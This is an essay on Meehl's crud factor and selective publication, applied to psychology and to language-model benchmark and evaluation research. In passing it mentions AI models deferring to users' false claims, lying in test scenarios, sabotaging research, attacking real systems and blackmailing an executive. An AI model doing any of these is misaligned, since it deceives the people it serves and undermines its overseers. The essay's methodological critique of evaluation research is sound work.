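These correlations exist in the whole population and are not sampling errors, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for them. They will turn up again in the next sample, and more clearly if it is larger. Each has a true explanation, which usually isn't the researcher's theory.

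Meehl argued for this by thinking about causes. Suppose someone asks whether males and females in Minnesota are equally good at naming colours. A person's score depends on a long list of causes, some genetic and some environmental. In a simplified form:

score = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Each X is a cause, and each b is its weight. The causes and their weights will differ at least slightly between the sexes, and, as Meehl argued in 1967, such differences practically never cancel out exactly. Two traits measured in the same people will practically always correlate, because their lists of causes overlap and the causes correlate with each other.

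No study could refute the strict claim that every correlation differs from zero, because a researcher can always blame a non-significant result on too small a sample. The typical size of the correlations matters more, since a correlation of 0.001 won't help anyone's theory.

### Fifty-seven thousand students

In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave a questionnaire to 57,000 high school seniors, asking about their families, schools, hobbies and plans. Meehl and Lykken cross-tabulated every pair of 15 variables from the questionnaire, and all 105 tables showed a statistically significant relationship. They then treated each hobby and school club as a separate yes-or-no variable, which gave 45 variables and 990 tables, and 92 per cent of those were significant. The typical variable had a significant relationship with 41 of the other 44.

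People with no siblings were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Among Baptists, 83 per cent said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 per cent of Lutherans. Lutherans also differed by synod. In the Missouri Synod, 67 per cent sang or played an instrument, compared with 58 per cent in another synod. Meehl found some of these differences easy to explain, often in several ways, and others completely baffling.

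With 57,000 students, a correlation of about 0.008 is enough for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the survey shows that the correlations are everywhere, but not that they are strong. The examples give a rough idea of their strength. If the two groups in each comparison were the same size, the difference in dancing would equal a correlation of about 0.17, and the difference in music one of about 0.09. Meehl presumably picked the more striking cases.

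Meehl's other example was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 550 statements that people mark as true or false. The Mayo Clinic had given it to about 25,000 people of each sex. Men and women differed significantly on 507 of the statements, though only 60 belonged to the scale that was supposed to measure femininity. The 507 included "My hands and feet are usually warm enough" and "I think Lincoln was greater than Washington". Someone who predicted the direction of each difference by tossing a coin would have found a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction on about 46 per cent of the 550 statements.

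### A lottery of theories

In 1990 Meehl returned to the two urns of 1967 and worked out how often a worthless theory would succeed with realistic numbers. This time a psychologist draws a theory from one pot and a pair of variables, X and Y, from another, and picks the direction of the "predicted" correlation arbitrarily. The typical true correlation between variables in the pot is 0.30. The calculation then goes as follows:

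1. The psychologist divides the subjects into those above and below the median on X. In a normal distribution, the upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below it, so the two groups are 1.6 standard deviations apart on X.
2. With a correlation of 0.30, they will be about 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 standard deviations apart on Y.
3. Meehl leafed through several journals and found that a typical study had about 37 people in each group. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.236, so the expected difference is about two standard errors.
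4. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires 1.65 standard errors. The power is about 0.64.
5. The arbitrary direction is right half the time, so the theory succeeds with a probability of about 0.32.

A theory with no truth in it therefore has about a one in three chance of success, rather than the one in twenty that the significance level seems to imply. If the typical correlation is 0.40, power rises to 0.86 and such a theory succeeds 43 per cent of the time.

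This makes a successful result much weaker evidence for a theory. Suppose a reader thinks a theory is as likely to be true as worthless, and a true theory would pass the study 80 per cent of the time. If a worthless theory would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass should raise the reader's confidence in the theory from 50 to 94 per cent. If a worthless theory would pass 32 per cent of the time, confidence should rise only to 71 per cent.

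Meehl thought that even this was too optimistic, because psychologists don't predict the direction of a correlation at random. Someone with a hopeless theory of intelligence still knows that people who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, and will predict a positive correlation. Psychologists also name most of their scales so that the good qualities are at the high end, and good qualities tend to go together. Meehl expected an even mix of positive and negative correlations only for political, religious and social attitudes, and perhaps not even there. If common sense always picks the right direction, the worthless theory succeeds 64 per cent of the time, and a success should raise the reader's confidence in a theory only from 50 to 56 per cent.

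Using one typical correlation is a simplification, but it changes the result only slightly. If half the pairs in the pot correlated at 0.10 and half at 0.50, the average would still be 0.30, but the worthless theory would succeed 28 per cent of the time instead of 32.

Some critics objected that nobody can define the population of all theories and all pairs of variables, so calculating a probability for a random draw from it makes no sense. Meehl agreed that nobody can define it, but pointed out that ordinary significance tests have the same problem, because the 5 per cent level refers to an endless series of experiments that nobody will ever list. A psychologist who rejects the random draw for this reason has to reject significance tests as well.

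That reply works against psychologists who rely on significance tests, but it doesn't show that 0.32 is the right number for any particular field, because the number depends on what is in the pot. The lottery is better understood as a conditional claim: if unrelated variables in a field typically correlate at 0.30 and studies have 37 people per group, a worthless theory will do about this well. Whether a given field meets those conditions is an empirical question.

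### How large the crud is in psychology

Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate figures on the average size of the crud factor. The highest values in the paper come from correlations within a single questionnaire. The clinical scales of the MMPI typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40, even though psychologists built them to detect distinct disorders, some of them nearly opposite. On a well-known test of vocational interests, the average correlation, ignoring sign, is close to 0.40. But people who answer two sets of similar questions in one sitting may bring the same habits to both, such as a reluctance to admit to anything embarrassing, so variables that researchers measure in different ways will probably correlate less.

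Later estimates are mostly lower. Ferguson and Heene, in *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'* (2021), searched two large data sets from aggression research for effects that were significant but trivial. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022), cite this work for the claim that crud may be as large as 0.10 in some fields. Their wording suggests that 0.10 is an upper limit, but Ferguson and Heene call their estimate a lower bound in their title.

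Weinerová, Szűcs and Ioannidis (2022), in *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, collected 12,412 correlations by hand from 243 studies. The median was 0.17, and the middle half lay between 0.08 and 0.33. They also extracted 31,157 correlations by computer from the text of papers, ignoring the tables. The median of these was 0.31, which they suspect is higher because authors tend to mention the larger correlations in the text. The hand-collected figures include whole tables of correlations, many of which nobody had predicted, so they are probably the better guide to crud. They are still not a random draw from Meehl's pot, since researchers measure things together when they expect them to be related.

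With these values, a worthless theory's chance of success looks less alarming at first. If the typical correlation is 0.17 and each group has 37 people, such a theory succeeds about 16 per cent of the time. If the correlation is 0.10, it succeeds about 9 per cent of the time, not much more than the nominal 5 per cent.

But many studies are now larger. Weinerová and colleagues cite a review of 93 preregistered studies, in which the researchers had published their plans in advance. The median correlation was 0.16 and the median sample was 268 people. With those two numbers in Meehl's calculation, the worthless theory succeeds about 34 per cent of the time, slightly more than in 1990. Researchers had set out to test the correlations in that review, so unrelated variables may well correlate less. Still, the comparison shows how larger samples can offset the benefit of a smaller crud factor. Preregistration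 makes it harder to hide failures, but it doesn't prevent a real correlation from having a different cause than the one the theory proposes.

Orben and Lakens, in *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), found that researchers often dismiss small correlations as crud, using the crud factor as a convenient excuse to ignore significant results they don't want. They argue that psychologists poorly understand the crud factor, and that it should be a large inconvenience for the whole discipline. A researcher who calls a rival's correlation of 0.08 crud should be prepared to apply the same standard to their own results.

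An effect's size is a poor guide in any case. Primbs and colleagues discuss the effect of aspirin on heart attacks, which is only 0.03 as a correlation. It looks small mainly because most people who took the aspirin would not have had a heart attack anyway. Conversely, a correlation of 0.30 between two questionnaires may be nothing but crud. Primbs and colleagues recommend comparing an effect with other effects in the same setting. For a correlational theory, that means finding out how strongly the same measures correlate with variables the theory doesn't cover.

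### Capability as a common cause

Language models' test scores tend to correlate with one another, as the variables in the student survey did. A model trained with more computing power, on more and better data, usually does better on nearly every test of knowledge or reasoning. General capability, the common component of these scores, can therefore make two tests correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

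Suppose that two scores are linearly related to capability, with correlations *a* and *b*, and share no other cause. The two scores then correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. If both values are 0.7, the correlation is 0.49. If one is 0.7 and the other −0.7, it is −0.49.

In the imagined study of deference, capability could easily produce the predicted correlation between agreeableness and endorsing false claims. A more capable model is more likely to correctly identify Canberra as the capital of Australia, so it endorses fewer false claims. Suppose developers have also trained their newer, more capable models to describe themselves less gushingly. Less capable models will then score higher on both measures, even if there is no general disposition to defer.

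The causes of these correlations are less mysterious than the causes of the link between being Baptist and dancing. Developers know how large their models are and how long they trained them, even if they don't always publish these details. But developers also choose how much safety training to add, so a safety score may rise or fall with capability for different reasons in different models.

In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this on a much larger set of benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), with more mixed results.

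### Fifty-three models and fifty-six benchmarks

Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Psychologists would expect two tests of the same concept to agree with each other, and to agree more than tests of different concepts do.

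They dropped eight of the 56 benchmarks before the main analysis. Four were so easy that they hardly separated the models. The other four seemed to rank models partly by whether they gave answers in the required format. One of these came with instructions to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. If the researchers had kept such benchmarks, how well models followed formatting instructions could have been another common cause.

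Excluding summarisation, scores on two benchmarks for the same capability correlated no more strongly, on average, than scores on two benchmarks for different capabilities. A correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores is therefore very little evidence of a special link between reasoning and knowledge.

The average correlation between two benchmarks with the same safety label was 0.29 lower than between two with the same capability label. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several things that needn't correlate.

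The researchers checked these results against individual answers by hiding some of them and trying to predict them, using either one score per model for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate scores shouldn't help much. On an accuracy scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, separate scores improved accuracy by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning tests therefore differed from one another at least as much as they differed from tests of knowledge.

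#### Scores that capability raises or lowers

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and according to Desai and colleagues its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

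Another bias benchmark, the fairness test from DecodingTrust, seems to have the opposite problem. The model reads a description of a person, including race and sex, and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. It scores worse if its predictions differ between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may get a lower score. Scores on this test correlated negatively with knowledge, and more strongly than they correlated with other measures of bias. Capability may therefore raise a model's score on one test of bias and lower it on another, which would make the two tests correlate negatively.

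Safety scores also tended to fall as capability rose on the benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour. For WMDP, this is almost true by definition. It asks multiple-choice questions about the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons, and a model that answers more of them correctly counts as less safe. Knowledgeable models will do badly unless they refuse to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted those refusals as wrong answers.

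Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. This correlation, too, is real and easy to explain. A general reluctance to answer would produce it, and any theory that mentions caution would predict it.

The crud factor is strong in some places and nearly absent in others, and safety benchmarks do not simply measure capability. Desai and colleagues found that the average absolute correlation of four kinds of safety benchmark (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than with other kinds of safety benchmark. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fitted its own label far better than it fitted any capability.

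#### Shared formats

Two tests can also correlate because they pose or score questions in the same way. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. The formats were multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a reference exactly, and free answers scored by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether an LLM judge scored them, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

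The second comparison is less convincing than it looks because the use of an LLM judge overlapped almost completely with the benchmark's subject. Every benchmark with a judge was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice test, had no judge. The other benchmarks without a judge tested reasoning or comprehension. Those benchmarks probably correlate with each other because of general capability, but the analysis would treat that correlation as an effect of their shared format. Only the multiple-choice refusal test can separate the two explanations. It agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with other refusal tests, which supports the importance of format, but it is a single case.

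The bias benchmarks provide better evidence. Several of them score race and gender separately. If they measured racial bias and gender bias as such, scores for the same kind of bias should correlate across benchmarks. But race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher.

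Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025), in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, discuss tests in which people decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. Earlier researchers compared five such tests and found that scores on different tests often correlated at only 0.18 to 0.44, though the procedures were nearly identical. Yet in some experiments, people's scores on upright and upside-down faces in the same test correlated at more than 0.7. Tree and colleagues found the same strong correlations within tasks in a new analysis, including for tasks about emotions. People seem to rely on tricks that suit a particular set of pictures, such as comparing hairlines, and these work whichever way up the pictures are.

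Desai and colleagues checked whether old models or one particular judge had produced their results. Nearly all the results held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38 compared with 0.21). Rescoring four benchmarks with a different judge barely changed the results. However, the panel leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, and many of its models are small.

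### The lottery with language models

Meehl's lottery is easy to repeat with models in place of people. A researcher draws a theory and two benchmarks at random, tosses a coin to predict the direction of the benchmarks' correlation, and runs a one-sided test across models at the 5 per cent level. The table gives the probability that a worthless theory succeeds. The calculation uses the standard approximation for a correlation and treats the models as independent.

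| True correlation between the benchmarks | 18 models | 31 models | 53 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the true correlation is 0.5, a worthless theory succeeds about a third of the time with 18 models and nearly half the time with 53. The 53 models in Desai and colleagues' panel come from 31 families, so the realistic success rate is probably between 45% and 49%.

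Benchmarks that have little to do with each other can still correlate at about 0.5. In the same panel, CALM, a benchmark of social bias, correlated at 0.57 with a test of whether two database entries describe the same thing. The multiple-choice test of refusal correlated at 0.50 with logic problems from the American law school admission test. In both cases, separate scores for the two benchmarks predicted the models' individual answers clearly better than a shared score did. The tests apparently measure different things but rank the models in similar ways, which is what Meehl meant by crud.

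If two safety benchmarks hardly correlate, a worthless theory that predicts a correlation between them will pass a significance test little more often than the nominal 5 per cent of the time. A reader therefore can't discount every correlation across models by the same amount. A theory linking reasoning to knowledge gets almost no credit for predicting a positive correlation, but a theory that correctly predicts a strong correlation between two measures of bias with different formats deserves a good deal. Weak agreement between benchmarks also threatens good theories, because a correct theory about bias will probably fail if the researcher happens to choose two benchmarks that measure different things under that name.

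Assuming a random direction, and so halving the power, is also more reasonable for safety benchmarks than it was for psychology. The direction is easy to guess for capabilities, since a model that is good at law exams will probably be good at medical ones. If researchers used common sense to choose the direction, a worthless theory about two capabilities that correlate at 0.5 would succeed 69 per cent of the time with 18 models, and 99 per cent of the time with 53. Common sense is less help to a bad theory about fairness, because it isn't obvious in advance whether a more capable model will get a better or worse score.

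### Adjusting for capability

If capability is the common cause, the obvious remedy is to remove its influence statistically, as Wang and colleagues did with their two knowledge tests. The usual method is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models of equal capability:

partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) ÷ √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the two scores, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with capability. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7 and *r* is 0.49, the partial correlation is zero, so capability accounts for all of the correlation between the scores.

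Nobody can measure capability perfectly. Suppose the researcher's measure correlates with true capability at 0.8. It then correlates with each of the two scores at only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the partial correlation between the scores is about 0.26, even though only capability connects them. With 53 independent models, a worthless theory that predicts a randomly chosen direction would still succeed about 29 per cent of the time. Adjustment helps, but a correlation that remains significant after adjustment may only reflect the part of capability that the researcher failed to measure.

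Desai and colleagues did not adjust for a general factor in their main comparisons, but they suggest that later studies remove the first principal component from each benchmark. This is the weighted combination of all the benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models. It has the advantage of drawing on many tests, but it doesn't necessarily measure capability. More than half of their benchmarks concern safety, and a study with enough refusal benchmarks might get a component that partly reflects how often models refuse. Removing it would remove some of the safety differences the study was meant to explain. A researcher can avoid this by calculating the component from capability benchmarks alone.

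Adjusting for a variable can also mislead even when the variable is measured perfectly. Rohrer (2018) warns researchers using observational data not to control for mediators or colliders. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose a theory predicts that longer training makes models more deceptive because it makes them better at working out what people will believe. Capability is then a mediator, so a researcher who compares only models of equal capability will remove most of the predicted effect and may reject a correct theory.

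A collider is a variable that two others both affect. If a test of knowledge counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is a collider, because it depends on both what a model knows and how cautious it is. If two models have the same score but one refuses far more often, that one must know more, or it would have scored lower. Adjusting for the score therefore creates a correlation between caution and knowledge, even if the two are unrelated among models in general.

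Rohrer adds that an unrepresentative sample can have the same effect. Companies don't release every model they train. If they release only those that are very capable or very safe, the released models will show a trade-off between capability and safety that doesn't exist among all the models they trained. No adjustment based on released models alone can reliably reveal this.

Whether to adjust depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a model avoids stereotypes on BBQ because it reads the questions carefully, its users still get fewer biased answers, so someone choosing a model for a hiring department has no reason to subtract the benefit of careful reading. But a researcher testing a theory about models' attitudes to men and women has to account for careful reading as a rival explanation.

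Sometimes the researcher can do this without a statistical adjustment. In the study of deference, a model may endorse a false claim out of ignorance. The researcher could first ask each model about every claim neutrally, and then test it only on the falsehoods it rejected. If a model rejects the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user who asserts it, ignorance doesn't explain the agreement. More capable models might still be more confident in what they know, and resist the user for that reason. The researcher would then have to decide whether to treat that confidence as a rival explanation or as part of the disposition to defer.

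## Pilot studies and selective publication

The crud factor lets worthless theories pass some tests, but they fail others. Readers could allow for these failures if they saw them all, but Meehl's next three factors keep some of them unpublished. A researcher may abandon an idea after a disappointing pilot study (factor 7), finish the main study but never submit it (factor 8), or submit it and have an editor reject it (factor 9).

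### Small studies that nobody reports

Psychologists often use the word "pilot" for a check that the equipment works or that subjects understand the instructions. Meehl was concerned with what he called a true pilot, a small-scale version of the main study with the same variables, instruments and way of choosing or assigning subjects. Researchers run true pilots to see whether there seems to be an effect and to estimate how many subjects the main study will need to reach significance.

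When a pilot shows no sign of the effect, the researcher usually moves on. Meehl had done this too, in studies of animals and of people, and didn't think it disgraceful. But if a theory predicts an effect and a properly conducted pilot doesn't find one, the result is evidence against the theory, and it never gets into the literature. Meehl thought that a single area of soft psychology might produce thousands of unpublished pilots a year, including student projects.

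Suppose a pilot is added to Meehl's lottery. A worthless theory again predicts the direction of a correlation, and is right only by chance. The true correlation is 0.30, so the high and low groups differ by 0.48 standard deviations. The researcher first tries the study with ten people in each group, and continues only if the difference is in the predicted direction. This happens 86 per cent of the time if the prediction is right and 14 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Half the ideas are therefore dropped, and 86 per cent of those that remain predict the right direction. With 37 people per group, the main study then succeeds about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent without a pilot.

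Researchers can also use the pilot to estimate roughly how large the difference is, and so how large a sample to collect. About 94 people per group would give 95 per cent power, and the worthless theory would then succeed in about 82 per cent of main studies. If the typical correlation in the field were only 0.10, the same power would take about 850 people per group, which is a lot to interview but manageable with questionnaires. Researchers who choose their sample size to achieve high power can therefore get significant results even where the crud is weak.

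Meehl had just complained about small samples, and larger ones do help good theories, but they help worthless theories more. With 37 people per group and no pilot, a correct theory that predicts this difference succeeds 64 per cent of the time, twice as often as a worthless one. With the pilot and the larger sample, the correct theory succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the worthless one 82 per cent. If a reader starts out thinking the theory is as likely to be correct as worthless, a success in the main study should then raise their confidence in it from 50 to only 54 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without the pilot and larger sample.

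Meehl also described an extreme case in which researchers always run accurate pilots, drop every idea whose pilot points the wrong way, and test the rest on enormous samples. Every prediction that reached a journal would then succeed, and every theory would look well supported, even if none contained any truth. Meehl called this a nightmare. It can't fully happen, because time and money run out, but he didn't know how far from it psychology was. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, complains that published studies support nearly all the hypotheses they test. Meehl's nightmare would produce that pattern, but so would a field with true theories and large studies.

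Real pilots are also less accurate than the nightmare scenario requires. In the example with ten people per group, a pilot that finds a difference in the right direction overstates it by about a quarter on average, so a researcher who relies on it will make the main study too small. A researcher with a correct theory will also abandon it 14 per cent of the time.

### Finished studies in the drawer

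When his department moved to a new building, Meehl went through his old files and threw out the studies he knew he would never publish. Some had adequate samples but showed no trend, which was his only reason for not submitting them. Others were experiments with a colleague on whether rats learn a maze without a reward, where the p-values were around 0.10 and he couldn't conclude much either way. He had also held back some significant results, because his teachers at Minnesota looked down on clinical tests that separated two groups significantly but with too much overlap to be useful.

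Some of the colleagues who admitted to favouring significant results defended the habit by citing Fisher's point that a null result proves nothing. Meehl replied that, if so, they arguably shouldn't have done the experiment, because they were only going to count it if it favoured the theory. Editors can give the same defence, especially when a study is so small that low power might explain the null result.

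Meehl had found no hard data on editors, but a count of what they published had existed for thirty years. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling reported on the articles that four leading psychology journals had published in 1955. Of those that used significance tests, only 2.7 per cent failed to reject the null hypothesis. Good theories alone can hardly explain this, because Cohen's estimates for a volume of a leading journal from a few years later imply that about 17 per cent of tests should have failed even if every theory was right and every effect was large. The comparison is rough because articles often contain several tests, and Sterling's count can't show whether authors or editors did the selecting.

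Registered reports, a newer kind of article, allow a better comparison because a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with 152 ordinary articles, using the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers sometimes use registered reports to repeat studies they doubt, which would lower the second figure, but according to the paper's preprint, it rises only to 50 per cent when direct replications are left out.

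If the hypotheses in ordinary articles were also right half the time, and selection were the only cause of the gap, journals would have to publish every success and about one failure in 24. Selection probably isn't the only cause, since researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format and may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

A failure can also turn into a success before the article is finished, for example when a researcher analyses the data in several ways and reports only the analysis that worked. Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025), in *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, list 40 practices that are likely to mislead but fall short of fraud. They cite a survey of 2,155 American psychologists in which between 1.7 and 66.5 per cent admitted to having used a practice at least once, depending on the practice. Two researchers in Germany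 reworded the questions and allowed for how often people used the practices, and their estimates were about a fifth as high.

### Authors or editors?

Separating factor 8 from factor 9 requires a complete list of the studies researchers carried out, including unpublished ones. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses such a list from the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of the public. TESS accepts only proposals that pass peer review and have adequate statistical power, so poor design is an unlikely reason for a result to go unpublished.

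Of the 221 experiments analysed, 41 per cent strongly supported the researchers' hypotheses, 37 per cent gave mixed results and 22 per cent gave null results. About 60 per cent of the strong results were published, but only 20 per cent of the null ones. Researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results, which accounts for most of those that went unpublished. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to publication.

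This is good evidence for selective submission. It is only weak evidence against selective editing, because the percentages imply that researchers wrote up only about 17 null results, and the study could easily have missed a moderate bias among editors. Franco and colleagues also cite several medical studies that followed research from registration or a conference abstract and found little or no editorial bias against null findings. Selective submission, Meehl's eighth factor, therefore has much firmer support than selective editing, his ninth.

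Editors may still influence whether authors write up null results. Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed emails from researchers who had not written one up. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish the result, even if they found it interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The other two had eventually used smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, and published papers that supported their original hypotheses.

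Most of these studies fall outside Meehl's thesis, since TESS experiments normally assign people to conditions at random. Franco and colleagues argue that selective publication is probably at least as severe elsewhere. A researcher who has spent months winning a grant has more reason to publish a disappointing result than someone who has spent an afternoon with an existing data set.

### Trying prompts until one works

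By that reasoning, research on language models ought to be especially prone to abandoned pilots. A psychologist has to recruit people even for a small trial, but a researcher can try a new scenario on a language model in minutes. Before deciding what to report, the researcher may try dozens of scenarios, several wordings of each, and several models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing tests of high-stakes behaviour "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Anthropic was arguing that research teams should compare notes because none can explore all the possibilities alone, but the same freedom also lets a researcher search for a result without quite intending to.

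For example, a researcher might write 30 scenarios that tempt a model to lie, run each one 20 times, and keep the scenario that produces the most lies. Even if the model has a 10 per cent chance of lying in every scenario, the highest rate among the 30 will be 25 per cent or more about three times in four. Running the chosen scenario again with new random samples would expose the mistake, since the rate would probably fall towards 10 per cent.

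Rerunning the chosen scenario doesn't correct the selection bias if the scenarios differ in how often they produce lies. The chosen one may reliably produce lies in 60 per cent of runs, while the discarded ones produce almost none. The 60 per cent figure is then accurate for that scenario but very misleading about how often the model lies in general. This kind of search is reasonable when the aim is to find a model's worst behaviour before its release. It is a problem when someone uses the result to support a theory about the model's character and readers don't know whether the scenario was the only one tested or the worst of 200.

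Researchers can also choose which correlations across models to pursue. A researcher who gives the same models six tests has 15 correlations to look through. Even if the tests were all unrelated, at least one correlation would have about an even chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level. The crud factor raises that chance. Wang and colleagues' early look at seven models showed a trade-off that did not last. If they had found no trend at that stage and dropped the question, nobody would have heard about it.

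### Choosing who does the labelling

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how far such choices can change a conclusion when social scientists use language models to label texts. By "hacking" they mean something like searching for a significant result. For example, a political scientist might have a model classify sentences from party manifestos, instead of paying people to do it, to find out whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

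They collected 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, and formulated 2,361 hypotheses of this kind. They then had 18 models label the texts, using at least five plausible prompts for each task, and checked whether the labels from each combination of model and prompt led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98 per cent of cases and at least one showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68 per cent. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 70 per cent of the hypotheses with no difference. A reviewer would have little chance of noticing that a combination had been chosen for its result, because each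 one looks reasonable by itself.

The highest of these percentages describe what a researcher could achieve by searching through all 90 combinations of the 18 models and five prompts. But the conclusions were often wrong without any search. On average, labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a significant difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none, and failed to reproduce 32 per cent of the differences that the human labels showed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the more capable ones made fewer errors, so current models would probably do better, although Baumann and colleagues found that the gains got smaller as the models got larger.

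Some of the false positives may be small but real differences that the human labels did not reveal. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human result is itself an estimate.

Most models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. A researcher who uses only one combination is therefore more likely to harm a good theory than to help a bad one. The experimenter errors that Meehl listed separately have a similar effect. Results become biased in favour of bad theories when a researcher tries several combinations and reports only the one that worked. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to report every combination they tried and to publish their choices in advance.

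Baumann and colleagues studied models used as research assistants to label data, but an LLM judge does the same job when it decides whether a model under study has cheated or flattered a user. In the imagined study of deference, judges might differ on which polite replies endorse the false claim. A researcher who tried four judges and kept the one that gave the clearest correlation would be doing what Baumann and colleagues warn about. The choice of judge doesn't always matter, as Desai and colleagues found when they tried a second one.

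These figures don't measure how often people who evaluate language models search for a result or leave a null result unpublished. Measuring that would require something like the TESS archive. The records are better than in psychology, because programs usually log every run, including those from abandoned pilots, whereas a psychologist counting the abandoned pilots of 1985 would have had to rely on people's memories.

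### When the developer controls what others publish

The company that makes a language model can sometimes edit an article about it. Meehl had no reason to consider this filter, because the people who take part in a psychology experiment can't edit the article about it. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale without much help from its developer. But they need the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model or to look at how the company trained a model, and the company can attach conditions.

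In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors, so it lets outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian report on the agreement (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

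Nobody knows which studies a psychologist has left in the file drawer, or whether there are any. Redactions are quite different when METR has the right to comment on them, because it can tell readers that something is missing and whether it should be. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

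Redactions could still remove a result along with the confidential details. If a finding depends on some feature of a model's architecture, METR may not be able to explain it without describing that feature. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's power as covering "certain sensitive findings", which is looser than the terms Sizov quotes. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose whether to admit its examiners.

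OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Under agreements it announced in November 2026, outside assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays. A delayed result still appears, but people may already have chosen a model or written a review of the evidence by then.

Companies have more reason to hold back alarming results than reassuring ones, and this can reverse the bias. Meehl's three factors remove failed predictions from the published record. But if a theory predicts that a model will sabotage research when it gets the chance, an alarming result is a successful prediction, and a developer who suppressed it would make a true theory look worse. Companies do publish some embarrassing results, such as Anthropic's long accounts of how its own models had attacked real systems.

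### The attraction of bad news

Researchers outside the companies often face the opposite pressure. An experiment in which a model blackmails an executive is more likely to make the news than one in which it refuses. Researchers can also post a preprint without an editor's approval, so a striking result from one scenario can reach the public within days, long before anyone has tried to repeat it.

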